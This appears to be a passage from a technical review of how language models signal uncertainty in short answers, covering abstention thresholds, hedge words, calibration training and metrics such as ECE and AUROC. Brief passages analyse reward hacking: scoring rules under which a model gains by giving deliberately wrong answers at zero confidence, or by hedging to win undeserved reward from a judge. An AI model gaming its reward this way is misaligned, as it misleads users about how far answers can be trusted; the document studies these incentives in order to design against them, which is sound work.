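|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1871 |
| 0.75 | 1871 or 1874 |
| 0.85 | The 1870s |
| 0.95 | I don't know |

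People face the same conflict between being confident and being informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified, even though they could have given a coarser one. When they were allowed to say "don't know", they often did so to avoid the conflict.

### Whether models follow a threshold

Stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still gave so many wrong answers that their scores were negative, lower than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

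Smaller models may respond more to a prompt's wording than to the threshold it sets. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 questions. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, abstention fell by 0.8 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. Abstention had little room to rise in that case, but raising the threshold didn't increase it without the instruction either.

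In one of Moon's variations, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" cut abstention from 20% to 9%, even though "I don't know" is only three words. A developer who asks for brevity may therefore get more guesses without intending to.

Larger models don't necessarily follow the number closely either. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was first tested without a stated threshold. It tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%, so it would probably have answered "1871" at 60%. When the researchers stated a threshold, Gemma gave its own confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold.

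A developer can apply the threshold in separate software instead of relying on the model to follow it. The software estimates the chance that each answer is right and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the estimate is below the threshold. In Moon's test at a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The models that could reply "I abstain" answered only 7%, with 82% right, and scored lower overall. But the estimates have to suit the questions. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than never answering.

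### Leaving confident answers unmarked

A model that is usually right can save words by marking only its doubtful answers. Suppose it marks every answer below 90% confidence, and that of its next 100 answers, 70 have a 96% chance of being right and 30 have a 60% chance. It marks only the 30. A reader who knows the rule can infer that each of the other 70 is at least 90% likely to be right, so those answers become more informative without getting longer.

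Without any marks, the best the reader could do is give every answer the overall figure of 85%, for an expected Brier score of 0.126. With the marks, she gives bare answers 96% and marked ones 60%, which brings the score down to

0.7 × (0.96 × 0.04) + 0.3 × (0.60 × 0.40) = 0.099

Marking doubtful answers works only if the reader knows the rule for when the system does it, and she can't learn that from one reply. A bare "1871" looks the same whether it comes from a system that marks its doubts or from one that never does. If she ignores the marks and takes every answer as 90% certain, her expected score is 0.128, slightly worse than if there were no marks and she knew the system's overall accuracy. Publishing the rule on a help page would help little, as with definitions of probability words.

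The method also fails if the model forgets to mark its doubtful answers. The better readers know the rule, the more a forgotten mark misleads them. A reader who takes silence as 96% will be 36 points too confident in an unmarked answer that has a 60% chance of being right. This adds 0.13 to her expected score on that answer, compared with 0.06 if there were no rule and she believed it at 85%. In this example, the marks do more harm than good once the model forgets more than 70% of them:

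0.3 × 0.70 × 0.36² = 0.027 = 0.126 − 0.099

That failure rate is plausible. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested left about 75% of their wrong answers unhedged, although they were given no rule for when to hedge. A developer should therefore measure how often the model omits its marks before encouraging users to infer anything from a missing mark. If separate software added the marks, the model could not omit them, but the software would still miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

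### Marks without words

A question mark, a colour or italic type can show doubt and adds almost nothing to the length of an answer. But the signal has to appear on only some answers.

In late 2024, the BBC complained that Apple's notification summaries had turned a headline into a false report that a murder suspect was dead. Six Colors' *Apple begins to tweak iOS AI summaries* (2025) reports that Apple responded in January 2025 with a test version of iOS 18.3 that put summaries on the Lock Screen in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. According to 9to5Mac, the software also warned people who turned the feature on that summaries "may contain errors".

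Apple italicised accurate and inaccurate summaries alike, so the italics didn't help readers decide which ones to check. heise online's *iOS 18.3* raised the more basic objection that users can't tell from italics alone that a summary might be wrong. Italics more often mark a title or an emphasised word. At most, they could show that software had written the text, which is useful to know but isn't a sign of doubt. To signal doubt, Apple would have to italicise only the summaries most likely to be wrong, and would need a reliable way to identify them.

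Colour has similar problems. Readers have to learn what it means, some can't distinguish red from green, and it often disappears when someone copies the text. Even readers who notice it may not use it well, as Villavicencio and colleagues found when they shaded doubtful words. Readers already associate a question mark with doubt, and it stays with the answer when someone copies it, but "1871?" can also look like a request for confirmation.

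A voice assistant could show doubt through timing and pitch, as people often do when they pause before an answer they are unsure of or let their voice rise at the end. But an assistant's pause may only mean that the connection is slow, and "1871" said with a rising pitch sounds like a question. Neither cue is dependable enough to replace "I think" when the listener is about to act on the answer.

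## Training models to hedge accurately in few words

Whichever short hedge a developer picks, the model has to attach it to the answers it is unsure of. Yona and colleagues found that asking for this in a prompt achieves little. Training can achieve more, but most training pushes models towards unhedged, confident answers.

### Why ordinary training favours confident answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For factual questions, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then scores the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. "Probably 1869" also scores the same as "1869", so this scoring does not encourage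 the model to keep the hedge. Kalai and colleagues found that most public tests also give no credit for expressing doubt.

Developers also train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, usually through a "reward model" that predicts which answer people would choose. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites earlier work in which this training made models' calibration worse, apparently because the preference data penalised hedges. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, though the direction varied. Overcorrecting a bias towards long answers can produce a reward model that scores a short wrong answer above a right one.

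### Training on hedged examples

The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, which here means training the model to imitate answers with suitable hedges. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to do this, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, using GPT-3 and arithmetic problems. They labelled each answer with GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label if GPT-3 was generally poor at two-digit multiplication.

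In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that gives each answer its own hedge. It first samples ten one-sentence answers to a question. For each answer, software counts how many of the other nine contradict it and converts that count into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" (0 to 0.1) to "certain" (above 0.9).

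| Year given | Number of answers | Agreement among the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 7 | 6/9 = 0.67 | likely |
| 1859 | 2 | 1/9 = 0.11 | almost impossible |
| 1871 | 1 | 0/9 = 0 | impossible |

A second model then rewrites the sentence to include the hedge, as in "It is likely that the Suez Canal opened in 1869." A simpler version leaves the sentence unchanged and adds "It is likely." at the end. All ten hedged answers go into the training data, including the rare ones, because training should change how the model words its answers without changing how often it gives each one. Building this data doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

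Eikema and colleagues applied this to three small open models, using 5,654 questions about obscure people and works. Generating the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They tested the models on new questions with a prompt that encouraged short answers. The table gives the faithfulness scores (cMFG).

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, asked to hedge | Trained, hedge in sentence | Trained, hedge at end |
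|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The largest of these models did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 with the hedge in the sentence. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that gave every answer the same hedge, one that readers took as 50%, would score 0.75 by the formula for constant hedging. The trained models did vary their hedges, so they had learned more than that, but we can't tell from the score how much more. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicted a number. It got the highest score on the original questions, 0.81, although none of its predictions was above 80%, so predictions near the middle of the scale evidently score well on this measure.

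The choice of hedges is also a problem for anyone using the method. On the obscure questions, the larger OLMo model called 34% of its answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Those labels may reflect how rarely it repeated the answers, but a reader will take "It is impossible that he directed the film" as a denial, not a weak guess. A developer could replace the lowest levels with "I don't know". Changing the phrases seems safe, since a completely different set of nine hedges scored 0.80.

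### Hedges based on correct answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can't correct a model that is consistently wrong, because it never compares the answers with the facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur added that comparison in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024). They asked Google's Gemini 1.0 models whether each of the models' own answers was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. They then calibrated these probabilities on a small set of questions with known answers, translated them into phrases using the University of Illinois survey, and fine-tuned the models on the hedged answers.

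The trained models' hedges were well calibrated on new questions from the same two datasets. The method works best when an answer makes a single claim, which suits short replies, because one hedge then covers the whole answer. It did not work on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so users get the least protection when they ask about popular myths. The models judged their own answers so unreliably on that test that Chaudhry and colleagues left it out of the training.

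The two studies disagree about where to put the hedge. Chaudhry and colleagues got the lowest calibration error with the hedge after the answer, and suggest that a hedge that comes first can influence which answer the model writes. Eikema and colleagues got the best faithfulness scores with the hedge inside the sentence, and suggest that this placement reads more naturally and is easier to learn. The studies used different models and measures, so both explanations could be right. In a notification that may be cut off, "Probably 1869" is safer than "1869, probably". A model that settles on its answer in hidden reasoning could put the hedge first without affecting that choice.

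The studies also give the same word different meanings. "Likely" means 55% to 70% in one and 75% to 86% in the other. This difference would mislead a user who switched between assistants trained on the two lists, even if both had learned their lists perfectly.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a similar method with only five levels, from "completely uncertain" to high confidence. GPT-5 writes the hedged answers, and the smaller model learns from them to hedge without being asked.

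### A reward for honest numbers

Imitation teaches a model which hedge to use with which kind of answer. A reward can instead let the model find this out by trial and error. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a stated confidence q, and scored the pair as

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81.

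One might worry that the model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong and state a confidence of zero, which would make the Brier score perfect. The expected reward rules this out. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected correctness is p and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model scores highest on average when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the chance that its answer is right. Its average score is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If 1869 has a 60% chance of being right, "1869, 60% sure" scores 0.36 on average, while claiming to be 100% sure scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0.

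Not every scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic score, another standard way of grading forecasts, also favours honest confidence, but it has no limit on how large the penalty can be. With it, the expected reward for an honest answer at p = 0.6 is

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07

The model would do better to reply "1066, 0% sure", which earns exactly zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so some answers deserved much more doubt than others. The new reward gave about the same accuracy as the ordinary one (62.1% against 63.0%) and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

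Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence that had been too high. The model's Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always said "62%" would have scored 0.24. On six other sets of questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21, down from 0.46 with ordinary training. That was still seven times the gap on the questions the model was trained for.

The choice of training target also affects calibration. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a reward with entropy-based targets reduced calibration error to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a Brier reward. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. The Brier version was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its remaining error would be easier to fix by relabelling.

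Damani and colleagues' model reasons at length before it gives a number, but a product can hide the reasoning and show only "1869, 60% sure".

### Rewards based on a simulated listener

A reward formula can use a percentage directly, but a word like "probably" has no fixed numerical value. A developer could assign it one from a list. Alternatively, a second model could read the answer as a user would, and the reward could depend on what it concludes, so the trained model learns which words produce the right belief. This second method suits words better than numbers because it can also account for tone, word order and the absence of a hedge.

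Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a speaker model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model then decided whether to accept each one. To stop the listener from relying on its own knowledge, they blanked out the answer itself and left only the surrounding words. They ranked the outcomes as follows:

right answer accepted = wrong answer rejected > right answer rejected > wrong answer accepted

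Training on pairs of better and worse outcomes made the model sound surer when it was right and more doubtful when it was wrong. In a test on 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, and their acceptance of right answers did not fall significantly. The model also began to say "I don't know" more often, although it wasn't explicitly trained to.

The answers in this experiment were long, and the model conveyed confidence partly through detail and an authoritative tone. A three-word reply has no room for either. Blanking out a bare answer such as "1869" leaves the listener with nothing to judge, so it must treat all bare answers alike. Only hedges could then show how confident the model is, and the 47% may not hold for replies this short.

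In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) called a model calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries and then had it write new paragraphs, which a simulated reader used to forecast the answer to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the correct answer.

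Unlike the earlier reward, this logarithmic one doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes, because it depends on how strongly the reader believes the correct answer, not the answer the model gave. If a reply tells the reader only that the canal did not open in 1066, the reader still has little idea that it opened in 1869, so the reward is low.

Band and colleagues found better calibration in tests with both people and simulated readers, and the improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies. But they worked with whole paragraphs, where a model can mention several possibilities and give each its own probability. Both listener methods also need a simulated reader that interprets hedges as people do. Petridis and colleagues found that models give most hedging words higher numbers than people do, so a model trained with such a reader would learn to choose words that sound too uncertain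 to people.

### When a hedge survives a length penalty

The rewards above don't depend on answer length. Developers who want short answers can subtract a small amount from the reward for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. The following derivation is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies.

Take Damani and colleagues' reward, replace the stated confidence q with the reader's belief r, and subtract λ for each of the reply's n tokens:

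expected reward = p² − (r − p)² − λn

Suppose the bare answer leaves the reader with belief r₀, and a hedge that adds k tokens changes it to r₁. The hedged answer earns more when

(r₀ − p)² − (r₁ − p)² > λk

Training therefore keeps a hedge only if the hedge reduces the reader's squared error by more than the penalty for its tokens. If the hedge conveys p exactly, the reader's remaining error is zero, so the penalty must be less than (r₀ − p)².

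In the Suez example, p is 0.6, and readers take "1869" as 90% certain and "Probably 1869" as 70%. Suppose "probably" adds two tokens and "about 60% sure" adds six. Each figure in the table is the squared error plus the penalty for the extra tokens, so the lowest in each column is best.

| Reply | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 0.090 | **0.090** | **0.090** |
| Probably 1869 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.110 |
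| 1869, about 60% sure | 0.006 | 0.060 | 0.300 |

The figures in bold are the scores a hedge has to beat at the two larger penalties. "Probably" scores well above the bare answer at 0.01 but not at 0.05, where the model scores highest by dropping every hedge. At 0.001, the penalty for extra tokens is so small that the percentage scores highest. "Probably" is the best of the three for any penalty between 0.0025 and 0.04.

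The penalty also lowers the 80% cut-off below which "probably" is worth adding. With these readings, the hedge reduces the squared error by 0.4 × (0.8 − p), so the cut-off falls to 75% at λ = 0.01 and to 65% at λ = 0.03. The model would stop hedging answers with a moderate chance of being wrong and hedge only its weakest ones.

Under an ordinary reward for correctness, adding a hedge doesn't increase the reward, so any length penalty favours removing it. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models with a length penalty. Every run ended with the model always choosing the shorter of two alternative constructions, however small the penalty. The change was more gradual when the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The preference for shorter constructions spread to similar constructions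 outside the training data, but to only one of four less similar kinds. The experiment didn't test hedges, so it is only indirect evidence that a length penalty would remove them.

Developers could avoid the problem by leaving hedges out of the token count, but they would then need another way to prevent needless hedging. A reward based on the reader's belief already does this, since adding "probably" to an answer with a 95% chance of being right raises the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0625. Without such a term, a model may learn to hedge to get undeserved reward from the judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, reduces the reward when a caption contains too many vague phrases. The number allowed grows with length and comes to one to three in 150 to 300 words. At that rate, a ten-word answer would be allowed about a tenth of a hedge, so the rule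 would not suit short replies.

### Steering a model without retraining it

Some methods change how a model hedges without retraining it. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) took the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question. They averaged these numbers over questions the model answered in doubtful words, then subtracted the average for questions it answered confidently. The difference is a direction that can be added to the model's internal numbers to make its wording more doubtful, or subtracted to make it more confident. Directions from three sets of questions were very similar, so one direction may work for many subjects.

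To correct overconfident answers, Ji and colleagues first measured how much the model's sampled answers differed in meaning. When a detector flagged an answer as a likely error, they added the direction in proportion to the gap between this measure and the doubt in the model's wording. They used the direction only to increase doubt. The table shows the results on short factual questions as percentages of all questions.

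| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors afterwards | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, but for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of that reduction came from refusing to answer. Ji and colleagues wanted graded hedges instead of refusals, but these two models often went directly from confident answers to "I don't know".

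Part of the effect also didn't depend on which direction the researchers used. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B in random directions lowered confident errors on one set of trivia questions from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction lowered them to 19.0%. On the other two sets, the real direction was clearly better than random ones.

Sampling many answers takes a lot of computation, so Ji and colleagues also tried predicting the model's uncertainty from its internal activations before it wrote anything. This kept most of the benefit on one set of questions but little of it on the trivia questions, where confident errors fell only to 22.3%. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that use someone else's model usually don't have.

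### Rewriting the answer afterwards

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* needs no such access, because it edits the finished answer. The researchers collected hedging phrases from three leading models and had another model insert each phrase into statements that nobody could check. Three small models, standing in for readers, then rated how confident each statement sounded. The resulting list shows each phrase's average confidence rating and how closely the ratings agree.

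The system estimates the confidence of each answer and rescales the estimate with a curve fitted to questions with known answers. It then finds the five phrases whose ratings best match the rescaled estimate and gives them to a model that rewrites the answer. For a one-line reply, this model seems unnecessary, since simple software could put "probably" in front of "1869".

The researchers judged the results partly by how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. They represent the readers' beliefs as a distribution with average μ, update it once the answer proves right or wrong, and measure how far it moves. They give more weight to the movement when readers agree closely. In that case, the surprise is approximately

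(1 − μ)/(2μ) if the answer is right, and μ/(2(1 − μ)) if it is wrong

They call this measure Faithfulness Divergence, although it compares wording with the truth and not with the model's internal confidence.

The measure wrongly favours understatement. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right. If its wording leaves readers 90% confident, the expected surprise is 0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.50. If the wording leaves them 75% confident, the expected surprise falls to 0.9 × 0.167 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.30. The second wording counts as better, although it leaves readers 15 points too doubtful.

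The method reduced surprise by up to 66%, but some of that reduction may come from more cautious wording. Calibration error fell by up to 58%, which is better evidence that the method works. The method also did better than asking the models to hedge. However, all the readers were simulated, so nobody yet knows whether people would interpret the rewritten answers as intended.

### What models learn from calibration training

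Most of these methods assume that a model trained to judge its own accuracy on some questions can do so on others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this with ten open models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, its chance of getting it right. They used questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and held back whole topics for the test.

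With training, the correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, although the first figure came from asking the models for a number and the second from reading a signal inside them. The predictions followed true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less familiar questions they more closely followed how consistently the model would choose the same option, whether or not it was right.

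On medical topics missing from its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted success on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Models trained on arithmetic lost this predictive ability when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

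So training on correct answers may teach a model where it tends to go wrong on familiar subjects, but on other subjects it seems to give little more than faithfulness. A model that always gives the same false date for a battle will probably still state it confidently after calibration training, unless the training included similar questions. This may also help explain why Damani and colleagues found much larger calibration error on new kinds of question.

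Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without reasoning, and measured an internal signal instead of hedges. Larger models that reason first may do better. In the meantime, developers should train and test on the questions their users ask.

### Which methods were tested on short answers

The studies differ widely in the length of the answers they used.

| Study | Answers in the tests | Form of doubt |
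|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A whole number | A word or percentage |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | A name or short phrase | A phrase from a list |
| Eikema and colleagues | Usually one sentence | A phrase from a list |
| Ji and colleagues | About a sentence | The model's own wording, or a refusal |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | A brief reply | A phrase added by rewriting |
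| Damani and colleagues | A short answer after long reasoning | A number |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | A long reply | Hedges, tone and detail |
| Band and colleagues | A paragraph | Words and numbers |

Several of these methods therefore suit short answers, but none of the experiments set a strict word limit. Eikema and colleagues came close by prompting for brevity, but a model that writes "It is likely that the Suez Canal opened in 1869" uses ten words where "Likely 1869" would do. Their results don't show whether the hedge would remain if a user asked for only the year. Moon found that asking small models for "a few words" cut their abstention by more than half, and trained hedges could be lost just as easily.

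Researchers could easily test this by giving the trained models the same questions with limits of 20, five and two words, then measuring how often the hedge disappears and whether the remaining hedges still match the model's confidence. They could also include short replies such as "Likely 1869" in the training data from the start. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning could produce these with a simple template instead of a second model that rewrites the sentences.

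## Measuring calibration when the answer is one sentence long

To find out whether a model hedges accurately, researchers compare the confidence it expresses with how often it is right. This is simple when the model answers "1869, about 60% sure". When it answers "Probably 1869", they first have to decide what number "probably" stands for, and their choice can affect the model's score.

### Turning hedges into numbers

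The simplest method is a fixed table. Eikema and colleagues took theirs from a 2022 review by Vogel and colleagues, which averages people's readings of 35 common expressions. A table is easy to use, and anyone can repeat the scoring. But models also write phrases that no table lists, and someone has to find the hedge in each sentence first. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan used a language model to find the hedges. A sentence might contain two, such as "I think" and "I could be mistaken", and a table has no rule for combining them.

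A language model can instead judge how confident the whole sentence sounds, as in Yona and colleagues' experiment. This works for any wording, but the judge may not read hedges as people do. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gave its judge models some human ratings as a guide and collected up to 180 scores per phrase. More scores reduce random variation but can't correct a mistake that all the judges share.

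Human raters avoid that problem but cost more. Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected human ratings of models' hedged sentences for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from plain statements to refusals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers per sentence.

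The researchers picked out workers who had always given refusals a 0, as instructed, and calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each level. They then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings required for the final test set.

This filter must have removed honest disagreement as well as careless ratings, since it would discard about a third of the ratings even if every worker were careful and the ratings followed a bell curve. Tao and colleagues accept that people could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as either 30% or 70%. The final set also has few confident sentences, with 64 at the "high" level and 988 at "moderate", although models usually sound confident.

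They used the leftover ratings to train a small model that converts a sentence into a number. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly and 17 for GPT-5 with Yona and colleagues' method. It scored a full set of answers in just over a second, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of sentences as those in the test. A version trained only on the five intended levels, without human ratings, was off by about 9 points.

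All these methods assign one number to each hedge, although readers disagree about what hedges mean. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead gave each phrase a distribution over the probabilities it could mean. "Maybe", for example, could have a curve that peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. When the researchers sort answers into confidence bands, each "maybe" counts partly in every band. With that curve and five equal bands, about 30% of each "maybe" falls in the middle band, 25% in each band next to it and 10% in each outer band.

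### Expected calibration error

Once each hedge has a value, the usual score is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the value of a hedge and the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_h / N) × |a_h − v_h|

Here v_h is the value of hedge h, n_h is the number of answers that carry it, a_h is the share of those answers that are right, and N is the number of answers overall. When answers give percentages instead, researchers group similar figures into bands and treat each band as a hedge. The table gives invented results for 100 answers.

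| Hedge | Value | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 95% | 50 | 44 | 88% | 7 points |
| Probably | 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| Possibly | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 points |

ECE = 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.5 points

If the researcher's table had put "almost certainly" at 90% and "probably" at 60%, the same answers would have had an ECE of 1 point. A developer who chooses the table after seeing the results can therefore make a model look much better calibrated than it is.

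ECE also doesn't measure resolution. Suppose a second model also gets 70 of 100 answers right but puts "probably" on all of them. Its ECE is zero, so it scores better than the first model. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with 0.18 for the model with three hedges and 0.21 for the one that always writes "probably".

In Wang and colleagues' tests on a set of science questions, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 when it chose from a list of phrases and 0.18 when it gave probabilities. With phrases, it got 73% of the answers right and had a Brier score of 0.19. Saying "73%" every time would have scored 0.20, so the phrases were fairly well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly. GPT-4o had also supplied the list of phrases and their values. Such values gave better calibration than values from a survey of people, but the people who read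 the phrases may not give them the same values.

Using distributions changes what ECE measures. A model that answers "maybe" every time and is right half the time has an ECE of zero if "maybe" is fixed at 50%. With the curve described above, its ECE is about 19 points, the average distance between a reading of "maybe" and 50%. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what readers believe, but even a model that uses a vague phrase well can't reach zero, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

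Wang and colleagues also used their method to suggest replacement words. In 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, they treated the more detailed CT report as the truth and found that radiologists were generally overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". For fluid in the lungs, the suggested replacement for "likely" was "may". A developer could correct a model's hedges in the same way without lengthening the answer.

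### AUROC and ties

AUROC measures whether right answers are worded more confidently than wrong ones. The first model in the example gave 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Which answer has the stronger hedge? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The right one | 1,272 |
| Neither, because the hedges are the same | 576 |
| The wrong one | 252 |

Each tie counts as half, so

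AUROC = (1,272 + 576/2) / 2,100 = 0.74

The model that always writes "probably" has 2,100 ties and an AUROC of 0.5.

Ties limit how well a short list of hedges can score. If the first model had used finer hedges and ranked every tied pair correctly, its AUROC would have been 0.88. For a calibrated model whose confidence is evenly spread from 0 to 1, the AUROC with K equal levels is

5/6 − 1/(3K²)

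The result is 0.75 with two levels, 0.80 with three, 0.82 with five and 0.83 with a continuous scale. A study that compares a few hedges with percentages may therefore find a difference of several hundredths due only to the number of levels.

AUROC doesn't depend on what the hedges mean, so it wouldn't change if the first model replaced "possibly" with "fairly likely" and kept its hedges in the same order of confidence. Researchers need to report both measures, or the Brier score, which depends on calibration and resolution.

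### How well current hedges score

Tao and colleagues used their small model to score hedges in answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard, short factual questions. They first asked the models each question plainly, then told them to hedge when uncertain, and separately asked for their confidence as a percentage.

| Model | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, percentage | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, percentage |
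|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The instruction to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. GPT-5's percentages were much better than its hedges at separating right answers from wrong ones, while Claude's percentages were useless for this. In a further test, GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens first. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to hedge without an instruction raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73 on a different set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

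These AUROC figures include refusals, which can raise them a lot. Tao and colleagues gave "I don't know" a confidence of zero when they calculated AUROC and left it out of ECE. A model that never hedges but gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 would have an AUROC of 0.75, because its right answers rank above the refusals and tie with the wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's 0.76 with the plain prompt may largely be due to refusals.

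Telling a model to hedge can make it refuse to answer more often, which may also help explain why this study found more benefit from a hedging prompt than Yona and colleagues did. The two studies also used different models, and Yona and colleagues compared hedges with the models' internal confidence rather than with whether the answers were correct.

### How many answers a test needs

If a share p of n answers is right, that share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If a hedge appears on 100 answers and 70% of them are right, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the true rate could easily be from 61% to 79%. For the 31 answers that GPT-4o marked "fairly certain" in Liu, Zong and colleagues' study, the standard error was 8.6 points.

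To tell a hedge that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

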